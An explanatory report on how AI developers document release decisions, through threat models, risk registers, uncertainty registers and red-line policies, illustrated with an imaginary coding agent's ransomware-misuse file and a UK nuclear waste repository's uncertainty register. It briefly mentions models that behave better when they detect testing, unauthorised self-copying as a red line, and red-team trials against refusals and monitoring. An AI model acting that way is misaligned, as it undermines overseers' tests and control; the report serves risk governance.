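# The documents behind an AI release decision: threat models, risk registers, uncertainty registers and do-not-cross policies

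## What a release decision is and which documents it rests on

A release decision is a company's decision to make an AI model available outside the company, with or without limits on who may use it and for what. It usually comes late, after the company has trained and tested the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers of the most capable general-purpose models deal with risk, points out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies approve that use than about public launches.

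A release decision usually involves several options. A company can release the model to everyone at once, or stage the release, starting with a small group and letting in more people as it learns what they do with the model. It can restrict the release to vetted customers or keep some abilities switched off. It can delay until its engineers have built a missing safeguard (a safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring, or limiting access). Or it can decide not to release the model. The company also chooses the form of access. With hosted access, users send their requests to the company's own computers, and the company can still change or withdraw the model. If the company publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy and the company can't recall it. The company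 therefore has to specify who will get the model and in what form before it can judge whether the release is safe.

The developer usually decides whether to release a model. Its own staff choose the tests and the danger levels, and its executives approve the launch. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object to this arrangement in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. In one of their examples, Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning threshold for its ability to help with cyberattacks. Newman and colleagues welcome the disclosure but find it chilling that Google alone had decided where the threshold lay, whether the model had crossed it and what to do about it. They note that food and medicine manufacturers are not the sole judges of their products' safety.

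Whoever makes the release decision needs the evidence in writing. Risk management standards, as Ziosi and colleagues describe them, require organisations to record the results of a risk assessment and review them at the right level of management. In industries where failure kills people, the record often has to show that nobody could reasonably have reduced the risk further. People also make release decisions under launch pressure, with money at stake, and a limit written down before the test results came in is harder to move quietly. If something goes wrong later, people can use the record to tell whether the company missed the danger or saw it and went ahead anyway.

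### Four documents and where they come from

Four documents can hold this evidence, and each belongs to a different question.

- *How could harm happen?* A threat model is a written account of who or what could cause harm through the system, by which steps, and what would stop them.
- *How bad is it, and how likely?* A risk register is a maintained list of identified risks, with an estimate of each.
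- *What do we not know?* An uncertainty register is a maintained list of the unknowns that could change the decision, with a plan for dealing with each.
- *What would make us stop?* A do-not-cross policy is a rule fixed in advance that forbids release, or requires a stop, under a stated condition, whatever the benefits.

The names of the four documents come from different fields. This report groups them because that makes release decisions easier to explain, not because a standard requires it.

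Threat modelling comes from software security, where Microsoft employees were developing it from about 1999. Adam Shostack, who worked there for nearly a decade, reduced it to four questions: what a team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) says the wording developed slowly between 2006 and 2014. A review of his book, IEEE's *Threat Modeling*, gives an older version that starts with what "you" are building. He later preferred "we", because "you" sounded like a consultant talking. He also warns against "building", because it encourages a team to re-examine the whole system instead of the part it can still change.

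The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* words the last question differently, as whether the team did a good *enough* job. Shostack sees the appeal for beginners but complains that "good enough" is hard to assess. Anyone making a release decision has to decide what counts as good enough, so his complaint is a fair reason to set the standard before the results arrive.

The term also changed meaning when AI developers adopted it. Security engineers use a threat model to describe threats to a system, such as a thief copying customers' data. AI developers mostly use one to describe threats the system poses to others, such as a criminal using a chatbot to write malicious code. Ziosi and colleagues warn that these are very different exercises. A release decision mainly needs the AI version, although a thief who steals the model's weights belongs in both.

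The risk register comes from general risk management. *Risk management* (2009), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defined it as a record of information about identified risks and gave "risk log" as another name. ISO withdrew the vocabulary in November 2023, but the definition still appears elsewhere, including in the *Risk Register* entry of the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary.

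The uncertainty register comes from the regulation of nuclear waste disposal. Anyone who wants to bury waste has to make claims about rock and groundwater over periods too long for any experiment to cover, so they also have to list what they don't know.

The do-not-cross policy comes from two earlier ideas. One is the engineering safety limit, a value that operators must not exceed while a system, such as a reactor, is running. The other is the "red line" of AI politics. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI site, describes red lines as specific, non-negotiable prohibitions and says developers should have to prove in advance that their systems will not cross them. The essay supports a public appeal from September 2025 that urged governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026.

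The essay acknowledges two difficulties. The first is that a red line only works if someone can test for it. A ban on a system copying itself without permission is fairly easy to define, because copying is an identifiable act. A ban on "power-seeking" is much harder to define, because it is unclear whether asking for more computing time to finish a harmless task would count. The second difficulty is that developers probably could not show today that a large language model will never cross a given line. The essay concludes that they should therefore build different systems. A company with a finished model and a launch date is likely to decide instead to write rules about things it can measure, which is roughly what companies have done.

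### Risk, and how much of it to accept

People in this field don't all mean the same thing by "risk". ISO 31000, the general standard for managing risk in any kind of organisation, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is a guide for people who write safety standards. It defines risk more narrowly, as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

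The difference between the two definitions matters when someone fills in a register. Under the ISO 31000 definition, "a competitor launches first" counts as a risk and can sit in the same list as "the model helps someone attack a hospital's network". A manager weighing the whole list would find that the first risk favours releasing sooner and the second favours holding back. Under Guide 51, the competitor's launch wouldn't be on the list. Ziosi and colleagues take the order of steps from ISO 31000 but give priority to Guide 51 for the content, on the grounds that the main aim with frontier AI is to protect people. That priority seems right for a release decision, since the company will consider lost revenue anyway.

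Guide 51 is also the source of two common terms. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. *Tolerable risk* is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Safety then means freedom from risk that is *not* tolerable, so a safe product can still hurt someone. ISO/IEC are wary of the word "safety" and recommend "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

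*Risk tolerance* is the level of residual risk that the decision-maker has said in advance it will accept. This differs slightly from the Guide 51 concept, which is based on society's values, because a company states its own risk tolerance based on its own values, and the two may not agree.

In older industries, the tolerance can be a number. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation guidance, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. They also cite the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. For risks between two such limits, engineers commonly apply the ALARP rule, which requires reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". In aviation, the regulator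 sets the figure for catastrophic accidents and the manufacturer has to meet it.

### How the documents feed one another

Ziosi and colleagues describe a scenario in which criminal groups with moderate resources extort money from small and medium-sized firms using ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The criminals use an AI model to collect email addresses, write the malicious code and compose convincing messages. Each step now takes less skill and time, so the attacks become more frequent and more of them succeed.

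This becomes a threat model once it includes the safeguards that would interrupt those steps. The team then takes a named risk from the threat model and enters it in the risk register, where someone has to estimate its size. That means estimating how many more attacks there would be, how much they would cost the firms, and how much of that would remain once the refusals and monitoring are working.

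The doubts then go into the uncertainty register. The testers may have failed to get the model's full ability out of it, and a patient criminal would do better. The refusals may not survive determined attempts to get round them, or someone may connect the model to better tools a month after launch. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to leave a safety margin for much the same doubts, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often omit it.

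A separate list of doubts is worth keeping because, in practice, risk scores hide uncertainty. A good risk register should already cover it, since ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of the vocabulary that replaced the withdrawn one, describes uncertainty as the root source of risk. But a "low" based on a hundred careful experiments looks the same on the page as a "low" that someone guessed in an afternoon, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores in particular can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. Some doubts also affect many rows of the register. If a model behaves better whenever it can tell that it is being tested, every estimate based on tests is off.

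Findings also feed back into the earlier documents. An experiment that settles a doubt changes the estimate of a risk, and a tester who finds a new trick adds a path to the threat model. Guide 51 describes the process as a loop in which the team estimates the risk, reduces it, and estimates it again until it is tolerable.

The do-not-cross policy is outside the loop. The company writes it before the results are in, and the people deciding on release check it first. In the ransomware case, it might forbid release for as long as outsiders can get the model to run the entire attack from a single request. If they can, the company doesn't release the model, however good it is at fixing bugs. If they can't, the decision-makers compare the residual risks with the risk tolerance, ask whether any open doubt could overturn the comparison, and only then consider the benefits.

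The order matters because a limit that is weighed against benefits becomes one more consideration, and a large enough benefit will outweigh it. Ziosi and colleagues describe respectable methods for this weighing, including cost-benefit analysis and a principle under which an organisation may accept one risk because it has reduced another by at least as much. A hard rule will sometimes be wrong, however. A model that can find security holes is valuable to defenders, and a rule written a year ago may forbid a release that would do more good than harm. The usual remedy is to revise the rule, preferably not in the meeting that decides the release. Some organisations also allow a *waiver*, a recorded permission to proceed although a rule or limit has not been met, but a do-not-cross policy becomes only a recommendation if waivers are easy to get.

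### What AI companies call these things

AI companies publish a good deal of similar material under other names. The umbrella document is the *safety framework*, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

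Nine of the twelve frameworks contain *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop. The thresholds are based on threat models, most commonly for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI keeps a threat model for each category of danger it tracks, and its internal Safety Advisory Group must approve each one. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them.

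Capability thresholds can resemble do-not-cross policies, but they often allow a model to be released with stronger safeguards. Some companies, including Meta, withhold a model that crosses a threshold or stop developing it. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI, which generally allowed release after a threshold was crossed if stronger safeguards were in place. METR counted nine frameworks with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Newman and colleagues treat "red lines", "capability thresholds" and "intolerable risk thresholds" as related ideas. I agree, but a reader who meets any of these terms still needs to check what happens when a model crosses the threshold.

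A capability threshold measures what a model can do, not the risk it poses. The likelihood of harm also depends on who wants to cause it and what stands in their way. Ziosi and colleagues criticise capability thresholds for often neglecting these factors.

A company usually publishes a *system card* alongside a new model. The card describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A *risk report* is broader and gives the company's overall assessment of the danger from its models. Either document can mix threat modelling, risk estimates and admissions of doubt in the same chapter, so an outsider who wants a list of the open questions may have to compile it.

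The most ambitious of these documents is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike a register, which is a list, a safety case has to reach a conclusion and support every claim it makes. Other industries have long used safety cases, and researchers, governments and some AI companies now recommend them as a basis for release decisions. So far, few developers use them, and only for particular risks. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that the method suits AI at all, because engineers designed it for mature technology, it loses value when the dangers are numerous or hard to model, and it cannot rule out a danger that nobody has thought of.

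## A release file filled in for an imaginary model

Wren is an imaginary AI agent that writes and runs code and can browse the web. Its developer wants to sell hosted access to any business that signs up. The numbers are also invented, and they are round to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. Wren's release file has one entry in each document, where a real file would have dozens, and it describes misuse only in general terms.

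### The threat model

| Field | Wren's entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal group of about five people who can program a little but can't break into a company network unaided |
| Aim | To lock a mid-sized firm's files and demand money |
| Steps | 1. Get an account. 2. Get Wren to do work it should refuse. 3. Keep the work going until it is complete. 4. Use the result against the firm. |
| What the model adds | Speed, and skills that the group lacks |
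| Safeguard at each step | 1. Identity and payment checks. 2. Refusal training. 3. Monitoring that suspends suspicious accounts. 4. The firm's own defences, which Wren's developer doesn't control. |
| Assumptions | Wren stays on the developer's computers. Nobody steals the weights. No employee helps the group. |

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says a scenario should name the hazard that starts it, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the points where a barrier may fail, and the final harm. "Hackers could misuse Wren" leaves out almost all of these. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios.

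The actor field is easy to neglect. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) identifies detailed descriptions of attackers as an underexplored part of misuse testing. The field matters because a bored teenager and an intelligence agency have very different odds of completing the same steps.

A team also has to choose which scenarios to write up. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine lists of actors, targets and types of attack, which for cyberattacks gives 560 combinations. They drop the implausible ones, keep those with a track record, and add a few new ones that AI might make possible. They admit that this favours familiar attacks over new ones.

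The file includes "What the model adds" because criminals already extort money from firms without using Wren, and the developer needs to know what difference Wren makes. The most direct way to measure this is a human uplift trial, in which one group attempts a task with the model and a control group attempts it without.

### Scores or numbers

The team now has to estimate how large the risk is. Many organisations would use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a colour or a level, such as "low" or "high". In a common version, the team scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the scores.

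The trouble is that these scores are ordinal, which means that they give an order but not a distance. A 4 is worse than a 2, but nobody has claimed that it is twice as bad, and multiplication assumes exactly that. Suppose that each step up either scale means ten times more. Likelihood 1 is once in 1,000 years and likelihood 2 is once in 100 years, while severity 3 costs $100,000 and severity 5 costs $10 million. A risk with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5 and costs $10,000 a year on average. A risk with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6 and costs $1,000 a year. The matrix ranks the smaller risk higher. (On tenfold scales, the team should add the scores, which puts the two risks in the right order.)

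Colours don't fix this. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. He also showed that it can do worse than chance when the frequent hazards are the mild ones. In a simplified version of his example, frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, "high" starts at 0.5, and each hazard's two values add up to 0.75. A hazard with frequency 0.65 and severity 0.10 is rated medium because its frequency is high, though its risk (frequency times severity) is only 0.065. A hazard with frequency 0.40 and severity 0.35 is rated low because neither value is high, though its risk is 0.14.

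Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the objection on infections from blood transfusions in Canada. They expected the awkward pattern to be common, since risk managers work hardest to make the worst events rare, and they found it in their data. Risks within the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix ranked the real infections correctly between categories, and they had to generate extra data points to produce a wrong ranking. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them.

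Defenders of risk matrices mostly praise how they help people discuss and communicate risks. Julian Talbot (2018) argues that the discussion a matrix prompts can be more useful than the rating. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends matrices for showing senior managers the main risks without overwhelming them with detail. Talbot also responds to the mathematical criticism by arguing that studying a badly defined matrix apart from the information people put into it doesn't reflect real use.

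That is a fair defence of using matrices to sort a long list in a workshop. It is much weaker when a company has to decide whether a risk is above or below a limit, because a category that spans a factor of 1,000 is too wide to show which. Wren's team uses colours to choose which risks to study first and numbers to make the release decision.

### Where the estimates come from

No one has a record of attacks using an unreleased model, so Murray and colleagues estimate the risk from four quantities: how many actors try, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. They estimate each quantity first without AI and then with it.

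Modellers split an attacker's chance of success into steps. They multiply the probabilities when the attacker needs every step. When any one of several routes will do, they work out the chance that all of them fail and subtract it from 1. Wren's criminals can get an account by opening one under a false name or by taking over a customer's. If each route works 30% of the time, independently of the other, at least one works 1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 51% of the time. If 20% of the groups with an account get past the refusals, and half of those finish before monitoring stops them, the chance of passing all three safeguards is 0.51 × 0.20 × 0.50, or about 5%.

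Each of those percentages has to be conditional on success at the step before. A group clever enough to beat the refusals is probably better than average at avoiding the monitoring, so a team that uses the average for both will get an answer that is too low.

Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate the chance of success at steps that nobody can measure directly. They rank the tasks in a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) by difficulty, then ask roughly this question: "If this is the hardest task the model can reliably do, how likely is a crime group with full access to it to succeed at this step?" Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts discuss their answers and revise them privately, and the modellers combine the revised answers. This procedure is called the IDEA protocol (investigate,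 discuss, estimate, aggregate). A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times to get a spread of results.

One scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work. The checks on this work are still limited, although one is clever. The researchers falsified three of twelve baseline probabilities and the reasons for them, then sent all twelve to a cybersecurity reviewer, who objected to all three false ones.

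In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Their risk models indicated that the AI of the time raised total risk in seven of them. Nine human experts made estimates for one scenario, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates at scale. The simulated experts roughly matched the humans on probabilities, but they often predicted smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attacks, and they expressed more certainty in their answers. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

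Wren's developer can't wait for the method to mature, so it needs to write down how wrong its estimates could be.

### The risk register

| Field | Wren's entry before the final test |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A criminal group uses Wren to lock a mid-sized firm's files |
| Likelihood | 200 attempts a year. 5% pass the developer's safeguards. Wren adds 2 percentage points to the chance that one of these succeeds. |
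| Severity | Severe: the firm can't operate for at least a week |
| Safeguards | Account checks, refusal training, monitoring |
| Residual risk | 0.2 severe incidents a year, or 4 with upper values |
| Owner | The head of misuse prevention, by name |
| Review date | 30 days after launch, or at once if an attack succeeds |

The central estimate is

200 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.2 severe incidents a year,

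or one extra incident every five years. The developer's risk tolerance for this scenario is 0.5 a year, so on this estimate Wren passes.

The estimates are soft, however, and the developer requires the result to stay under the tolerance with upper values as well. The team thinks that up to 20% of attempts might pass the safeguards and that Wren might add up to 10 percentage points to the chance of success:

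200 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 4 severe incidents a year.

That is eight times the tolerance, so the release fails.

One can object that 4 is too pessimistic, because both estimates would have to be wrong in the bad direction at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying 95% upper bounds gives a result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being candid rather than conservative, by carrying the whole range of uncertainty through the calculation.

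This is easy to do for Wren. Suppose that the two percentages vary independently and that each follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Suppose also that each central value is the median and that each percentage has a 5% chance of exceeding its upper value. The 95% upper value of the result is then about 1.7 incidents a year instead of 4, but Wren still fails. The average result is about 0.46, more than twice the central estimate, because high results lie much further from the central estimate than low ones do.

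The tolerance applies to each scenario, so the developer also needs a limit for the whole register. If the register had ten scenarios, each with a residual risk of 0.2 severe incidents a year, every row would pass, but the total would be 2 a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem when it compares its estimate of total annual harm with a legal limit of $1 billion for a single incident. It uses the limit only as a rough benchmark.

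Like Wren's, their calculation multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. They then multiply the result by a factor for the form of release, which is 1 for public access through the developer's computers, lower for vetted customers, and possibly higher than 1 for open weights. For example, if the developer published Wren's weights, users could strip out the refusals, and account checks and monitoring would no longer apply. The pass rate would be 100%, and even the central estimate would rise to 200 × 1 × 0.02 = 4.

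### Three hundred clean trials

The developer improves the refusals and monitoring, then hires testers to run 300 independent trials. Each trial is a full attempt to get through all the safeguards, and none succeeds.

This doesn't prove that the pass rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact solution, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 0.99% for 300 trials. The *rule of three* approximates this bound as 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who haven't yet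 seen a disastrous complication, for any series of more than 30 patients.

With 3/300, or 1%, in place of 20%, the upper result becomes

200 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.2 severe incidents a year,

and Wren passes. The old central estimate of 5% has to go too. If it were still right, 300 clean trials would happen about once in five million tests.

The team could have worked out beforehand how many trials it needed. To get the upper result down to 0.5, it had to show a pass rate of at most 2.5%, which takes about 120 trials with no successful attacks. With 300 trials, it could allow two successful attacks (an upper bound of about 2.1% and a result of 0.42), but not three. It should write these figures down before the test begins, so that nobody can stop early when the results look good or add trials when they look bad.

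### The uncertainty register

| Field | Wren's entry |
|---|---|
| The unknown | Whether the 300 trials resemble what real attackers would do |
| Claim it affects | That at most about 1% of attempts pass the safeguards, and so the upper result of 0.2 |
| Can anyone quantify it? | Partly. A new team can measure a pass rate for its own methods, but nobody can count the methods that no tester has tried. |
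| Plan | Pay two outside teams for every success, without showing them the first test. After a limited launch, compare their methods with the attempts that monitoring catches. |
| Deadline | Before Wren goes beyond its first 500 vetted customers |
| If it stays open | The limit of 500 customers stays, and the upper pass rate goes back to 20% |

The rule of three accounts only for the chance that the testers missed a failure through bad luck. It assumes that the trials are independent and that real attempts come from the same mix. If the testers wrote 300 variations on one trick, they have learned a lot about that trick but little about others. More trials of the same sort would lower the bound without showing whether other tricks work, so that doubt stays in the register after the test.

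Touzet and colleagues point out that real attackers also learn from failed attempts, so a model that treats attempts as independent will underestimate the chance of an eventual success. The estimate can also be too low if "attempt" means different things in the register and in the trials. The register counts 200 attempts a year, each a whole campaign by a criminal group. Suppose that each of the 300 trials had instead been a single try, and that a real group would make 50. Even without any learning, a 1% pass rate per try gives the group a 39% chance of getting through at least once. The upper result would then be 200 × 0.39 × 0.10, or nearly 8 incidents a year.

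Someone also has to ask whether the testers would have noticed a successful attempt. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a paper on medical trials, says that a report of no adverse events means little until the reader knows how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. For Wren, this means checking how the testers decided that an attempt had failed.

The last row of the entry allows a limited release. Suppose vetting the customers cuts the expected number of attempts from 200 to 20 a year. Even with the original upper values, the result is 20 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.4, which is under the tolerance. The developer can therefore start with 500 customers before the doubt is resolved.

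The figure of 200 attempts should have its own entry, since the upper calculation did not change it. In the cyberattack study by Murray and colleagues, experts' estimates of AI's effect varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attempts, than for probabilities. After the clean test, Wren would still pass with up to 500 attempts a year, so the plan for this entry could be to count attempts during the limited launch and project the number for a full release.

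### The do-not-cross policy

| Field | Wren's entry |
|---|---|
| Measurable condition | After a single request, Wren completes an entire attack on a sealed copy of a company network, with all release safeguards on, in any of 100 scheduled runs |
| Required action | No release to anyone outside the company. The developer must change the model or its safeguards before a new set of 100 runs. |
| Who checks | An outside testing firm does the runs. The head of safety, who doesn't report to the head of product, signs the result. |
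| Who may amend it | The board's risk committee, for future models only |
| Waivers | None |

This rule applies even if the register shows a residual risk of 0.2. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for unacceptable events. An estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten without anyone noticing, but it is much harder to dispute whether Wren completed the attack in a test.

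The condition needs more detail than fits in a table, especially the computing budget, because a model that fails every run on a small budget may succeed on a larger one. Anterola and colleagues propose a condition of this kind as a trigger for stronger safeguards, though not as a release rule. A model would meet it by completing a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. They fix the budget at 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), because models succeed more often with larger budgets and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off.

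They also require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the matter. But with the type of interval they use, one success in any number of runs puts the lower end above zero, so one success still trips the rule. For Wren, the developer simply writes that "any" success trips it.

Here too, a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks. By the rule of three, 100 runs without a completed attack are compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. If the true rate is 1%, Wren has a 37% chance of getting through 100 runs cleanly, and a developer who repeats the test without changing anything has about a 75% chance of at least one clean set in three tries. The policy therefore requires a change to the model or its safeguards before anyone tests again.

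## A nuclear waste repository and its register of uncertainties

Wren's uncertainty register is invented, but operators of nuclear waste sites in the UK have to keep real ones. The rule comes from *Near-surface Disposal Facilities on Land for Solid Radioactive Wastes* (2009), guidance issued by the Environment Agency, which then covered England and Wales, and its counterparts in Northern Ireland (NIEA) and Scotland (SEPA). The regulators expect an operator to submit an environmental safety case, which is a safety case for the people and wildlife around the site. It has to cover the years when staff look after the site and the much longer period after they leave.

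Under paragraph 7.3.10, the operator should keep a "register of significant uncertainties" and a strategy for managing each one. The strategy depends on whether the operator can avoid, mitigate or reduce the uncertainty, and on how reliably anyone can quantify it. For example, an operator who doesn't know how one kind of waste will decay could refuse that waste, add a barrier that works however the waste decays, or run experiments.

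The agencies add that uncertainties are not in themselves obstacles to making a safety case. If a company expected to lose its permit for admitting an uncertainty, it would have good reason to leave that uncertainty out of its register.

### Quantifiable and unquantifiable uncertainty

The three agencies treat uncertainties differently depending on whether they can be reliably quantified. The operator includes quantifiable ones, such as natural variation and statistical error, in the numerical risk assessment. An uncertainty is unquantifiable if the relevant data don't exist or would cost too much to collect. The agencies' examples include future human actions and severe earthquakes in a region that rarely has them. The operator has to keep unquantifiable uncertainties out of the main calculation and judge them separately.

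Their reason is that a number without a reliable basis "will devalue a numerical risk assessment into which it is introduced". In Wren's register, a guessed pass rate would make the final result a guess too, even if someone had measured the other figures carefully.

One objection is that leaving a doubt out of a calculation also gives it a number, zero, and an executive who reads only the total will treat it that way. The agencies partly answer this by insisting that unquantifiable uncertainties are just as real and important as quantifiable ones, and that the safety case must deal with both. They also accept that many uncertainties are only partly quantifiable. When there is a little data, the operator may have to split a single uncertainty into a part that goes into the calculation and a part that doesn't.

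The agencies suggest several ways to handle uncertainties that nobody can quantify. The operator can write separate scenarios, such as different future climates, and run a full risk assessment for each as if it were certain to happen. The regulator then considers each result alongside how likely the scenario seems. Even this would distort the picture for some "what-if" scenarios, so the regulator considers those one by one, without a numerical comparison.

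An operator can also use cautious assumptions. If it simplifies the calculation, it has to show that the simplification barely matters or doesn't understate the harm. When there are almost no data, it can use a "stylised" set of assumptions, which are arbitrary but plausible, consistent with one another and cautious.

Digging is the most useful example. The agencies are unlikely to believe that anyone will guard a site for more than 300 years after the last waste goes in. After that, someone might drill there for minerals, or archaeologists who know nothing about radioactivity might excavate it. Nobody can estimate the probability of such digging, so the operator has to assume it will happen and show that the people involved would receive an acceptable dose. The operator should still try to prevent digging, but the agencies warn that a surface marker might encourage it.

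Calculated risks over such long periods are only "broad indicators" of safety, so the agencies also want several lines of reasoning based on different evidence. An operator might compare escaping radioactivity with natural levels in the environment, or estimate how long radioactive substances take to travel through the ground.

People still have to make the judgements, and the agencies ask them to use a "balance of likelihood" instead of proof beyond reasonable doubt, so that remote possibilities don't influence the outcome too much.

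### One in a million a year

For the period after the permit ends, the agencies set a *risk guidance level* of one in a million a year for a person representative of those at greatest risk. The operator calculates this risk by multiplying the radiation dose by the probability that the person receives it and by the harm expected per unit of dose.

The unit is the sievert, which measures radiation by its effect on the body. For yearly doses below 0.1 sieverts, the agencies use a risk of 0.06 per sievert, which covers cancers and serious inherited effects. If the person is certain to receive the dose, the level corresponds to

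0.000001 ÷ 0.06 = 0.0000167 sieverts a year,

or about 17 microsieverts (millionths of a sievert). The agencies round this to "around 20". It is about a fiftieth of the legal limit of 1,000 microsieverts a year for a member of the public. If the person had only a one in ten chance of receiving the dose, it could be ten times as large.

This calculation lacks a probability for people who dig into the waste, so the agencies limit only their dose. The guidance level ranges from about 3,000 microsieverts a year for exposure lasting years to about 20,000 microsieverts for a short exposure.

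An operator has to add up the risks from all the situations that could expose the same person, just as Wren's developer had to add up the risks from its scenarios. It can't get under the one-in-a-million level by dividing a site into modules and showing that each passes alone.

The agencies chose the name "guidance level" to avoid suggesting an absolute requirement. They set the figure cautiously low so that the operator can compare it with the average risk without adding more caution. Wren's developer put the caution in the estimate instead, setting a tolerance of 0.5 incidents a year and requiring the upper estimate to meet it. Wren's average before the final test was 0.46, so it would have passed if the developer had used the average, as the agencies do. Either approach can work, but the people who decide need to know whether the caution is in the limit or in the estimate. Otherwise they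 may count it twice or leave it out.

The regulator ultimately makes a judgement, and is likely to be satisfied if the assessment is probably not optimistic, larger doses have correspondingly smaller probabilities, and the result is consistent enough with the guidance level. The agencies call this "good enough", a phrase Shostack disliked in threat modelling.

### The Low Level Waste Repository

The Low Level Waste Repository, on the coast of Cumbria in north-west England, opened in 1959 and is the UK's main site for solid low-level radioactive waste. Older waste lies in trenches, and newer waste goes into vaults. The operator, Nuclear Waste Services, plans to keep accepting waste until about 2135 (*2026 Environmental Safety Case for the LLWR*, 2026). It expects the sea to destroy the site within several hundred to a few thousand years (*Addressing Regulatory Requirements and Feedback*, 2026).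 The safety case therefore has to cover people who will walk on the beach while waste is washing out of the cliff or shore behind it.

The operator submitted the case on 1 May 2026, 15 years after its last major submission, according to PoliticsHome. The case has a main report and 18 supporting reports. One supporting report, Nuclear Waste Services' *Assessment of Long-term Radiological Impacts* (2026), describes how uncertainties enter the register. The assessment teams audited their work for uncertainties and for biases, meaning assumptions likely to make a model inaccurate. They spent the next phase removing, reducing or exploring the main uncertainties and biases, then updated the audits. In the register, they logged any that needed more work, along with uncertainties from elsewhere in the programme.

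The register is a separate document, dated April 2026. According to Nuclear Waste Services, it records how the operator has dealt with uncertainties and how much more data or calculation it needs. The safety case that DSRL (2021) produced for the low-level waste site at Dounreay, in Scotland, also has a *Register of Uncertainties*.

In its assessments, the Cumbrian operator sorts uncertainties into three groups: how the site will change, which model describes it best, and which values to put into the model. It told the regulator that these groups cover both quantifiable and unquantifiable uncertainties. They may well do so, but they are based on where an uncertainty enters the calculation, so readers still have to judge whether it can be reliably quantified.

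The long-term assessment has its own summary of the key uncertainties. Four of them are:

| The unknown | How the operator handled it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How long the cap over the waste will keep water out | Varied the start of decay and the rate of leakage, and ran separate cases with a worse cap | The risk from groundwater rises but stays below one in a million a year |
| How high the sea will be when it reaches the waste | Ran separate cases for high and low greenhouse gas emissions | The risk is just above one in a million a year with high emissions |
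| How strongly radioactive substances stick to sediment on the coast and in the sea | Ran separate cases with the highest and lowest values | The lowest values give a dose of 36 microsieverts a year |
| What waste will arrive in future | Used a best estimate, and calculated how much of each radioactive substance the site can safely take | Limits on the waste that the site accepts |

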